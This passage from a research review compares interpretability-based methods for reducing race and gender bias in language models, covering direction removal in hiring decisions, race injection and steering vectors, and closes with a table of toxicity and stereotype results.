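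The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the race direction using other clues. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.5 points or less for Mistral and Gemma-2, by 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

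This is the most successful intervention described here, and it could have failed on new résumés, new employers or new clues about race. But the task suits it unusually well, because the two résumés differ only in what they suggest about the candidate's group. Removing that difference almost guarantees equal decisions, whatever caused the gap. The gap may not have come from a stereotype, since a model that overcorrects for discrimination would also favour Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks make a similar distinction, noting that an edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving.

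In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), which used smaller models, directions for race transferred less well between decision tasks. Directions found in Gemma using university admissions also lowered the bias score in hiring, from 7.28 to 2.67. In LLaMA 3.2, directions from one setting did not meaningfully reduce bias in others. Nguyen and Tan conclude that a model represents race differently from one decision task to another. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and edited every layer, and either difference could explain their better results.

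### Whether removing race conflicts with adding it

Sun and colleagues reduced biased answers by injecting a representation of race into Llama 3, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing one. These findings are compatible because the tasks differ in whether the model already represents race and whether it needs to do so to complete the task.

In the hiring task, applicants' names and colleges make the model represent race, which the task doesn't require. Removing that representation leaves the qualifications. In the word-association test, Llama seems to treat "black" as a colour, so there is little representation of race to remove, and the association between the colour and bad things would remain. Adding a representation of race, however, may prompt the model to avoid a racist answer.

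Researchers could test this account. If it is right, neutralising race should hardly change Llama's answers about "black" and "white", but should move its answers about DeShawn and Jake towards 50%, because the model would then represent the two names more similarly. Injecting race into the hiring prompts should not close the gap and might widen it, because the models already favoured Black candidates.

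Neither approach is suitable for stories as it stands. A model that writes about a woman at a concert needs to represent that she is a woman, or it will get her pronouns wrong, but her job shouldn't depend on her gender. Strengthening the representation of gender could help the model detect the stereotype, or could strengthen the link between gender and job. An intervention for stories would have to weaken the connection between a group and a trait while preserving the model's representations of both, which BiasEdit attempts for single sentences.

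### Toxicity methods and their results on stereotypes

The table compares each kind of method on both problems. The scales differ, so the figures indicate only whether a method worked.

| Method | Toxicity | Stereotypes | Stereotype test | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing selected neurons or heads | Down 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium without 500 toxic neurons | Almost no change (D'Souza) or no reduction (Alam); BERT less certain of the stereotyped group (Voria and colleagues) | Sentence pairs, free answers, blanks | Some effect on other categories in BERT |
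| Editing weights | From 48% to 27% in GPT-2 Medium (ProFS) | Preference near 50%, with worse language scores (Xu and colleagues) | Sentence pairs | Only the three trained categories |
| Steering with SAE features | Large reduction, but incoherent text from GPT-2 at high strengths | Two general features lowered bias; a gender feature raised gender and age bias (Anthropic) | Multiple choice | Yes, not always as intended |
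| Adding a steering vector | From 31.2 to 13.3 in a small OLMo model | Average gains of 12.8% on BBQ but 1% on StereoSet (Siddique and colleagues); success with stated identities but not with neutrality (Neplenbroek and colleagues) | Multiple choice, sentence pairs, some free text | Separate vector for each category |
| Removing or fixing a direction | From 0.453 to 0.245 in GPT-2 Medium | Hiring gaps of up to 11 points fell below 2.5 (Karvonen and Marks) | Yes-or-no decisions | Only Black/White and male/female |
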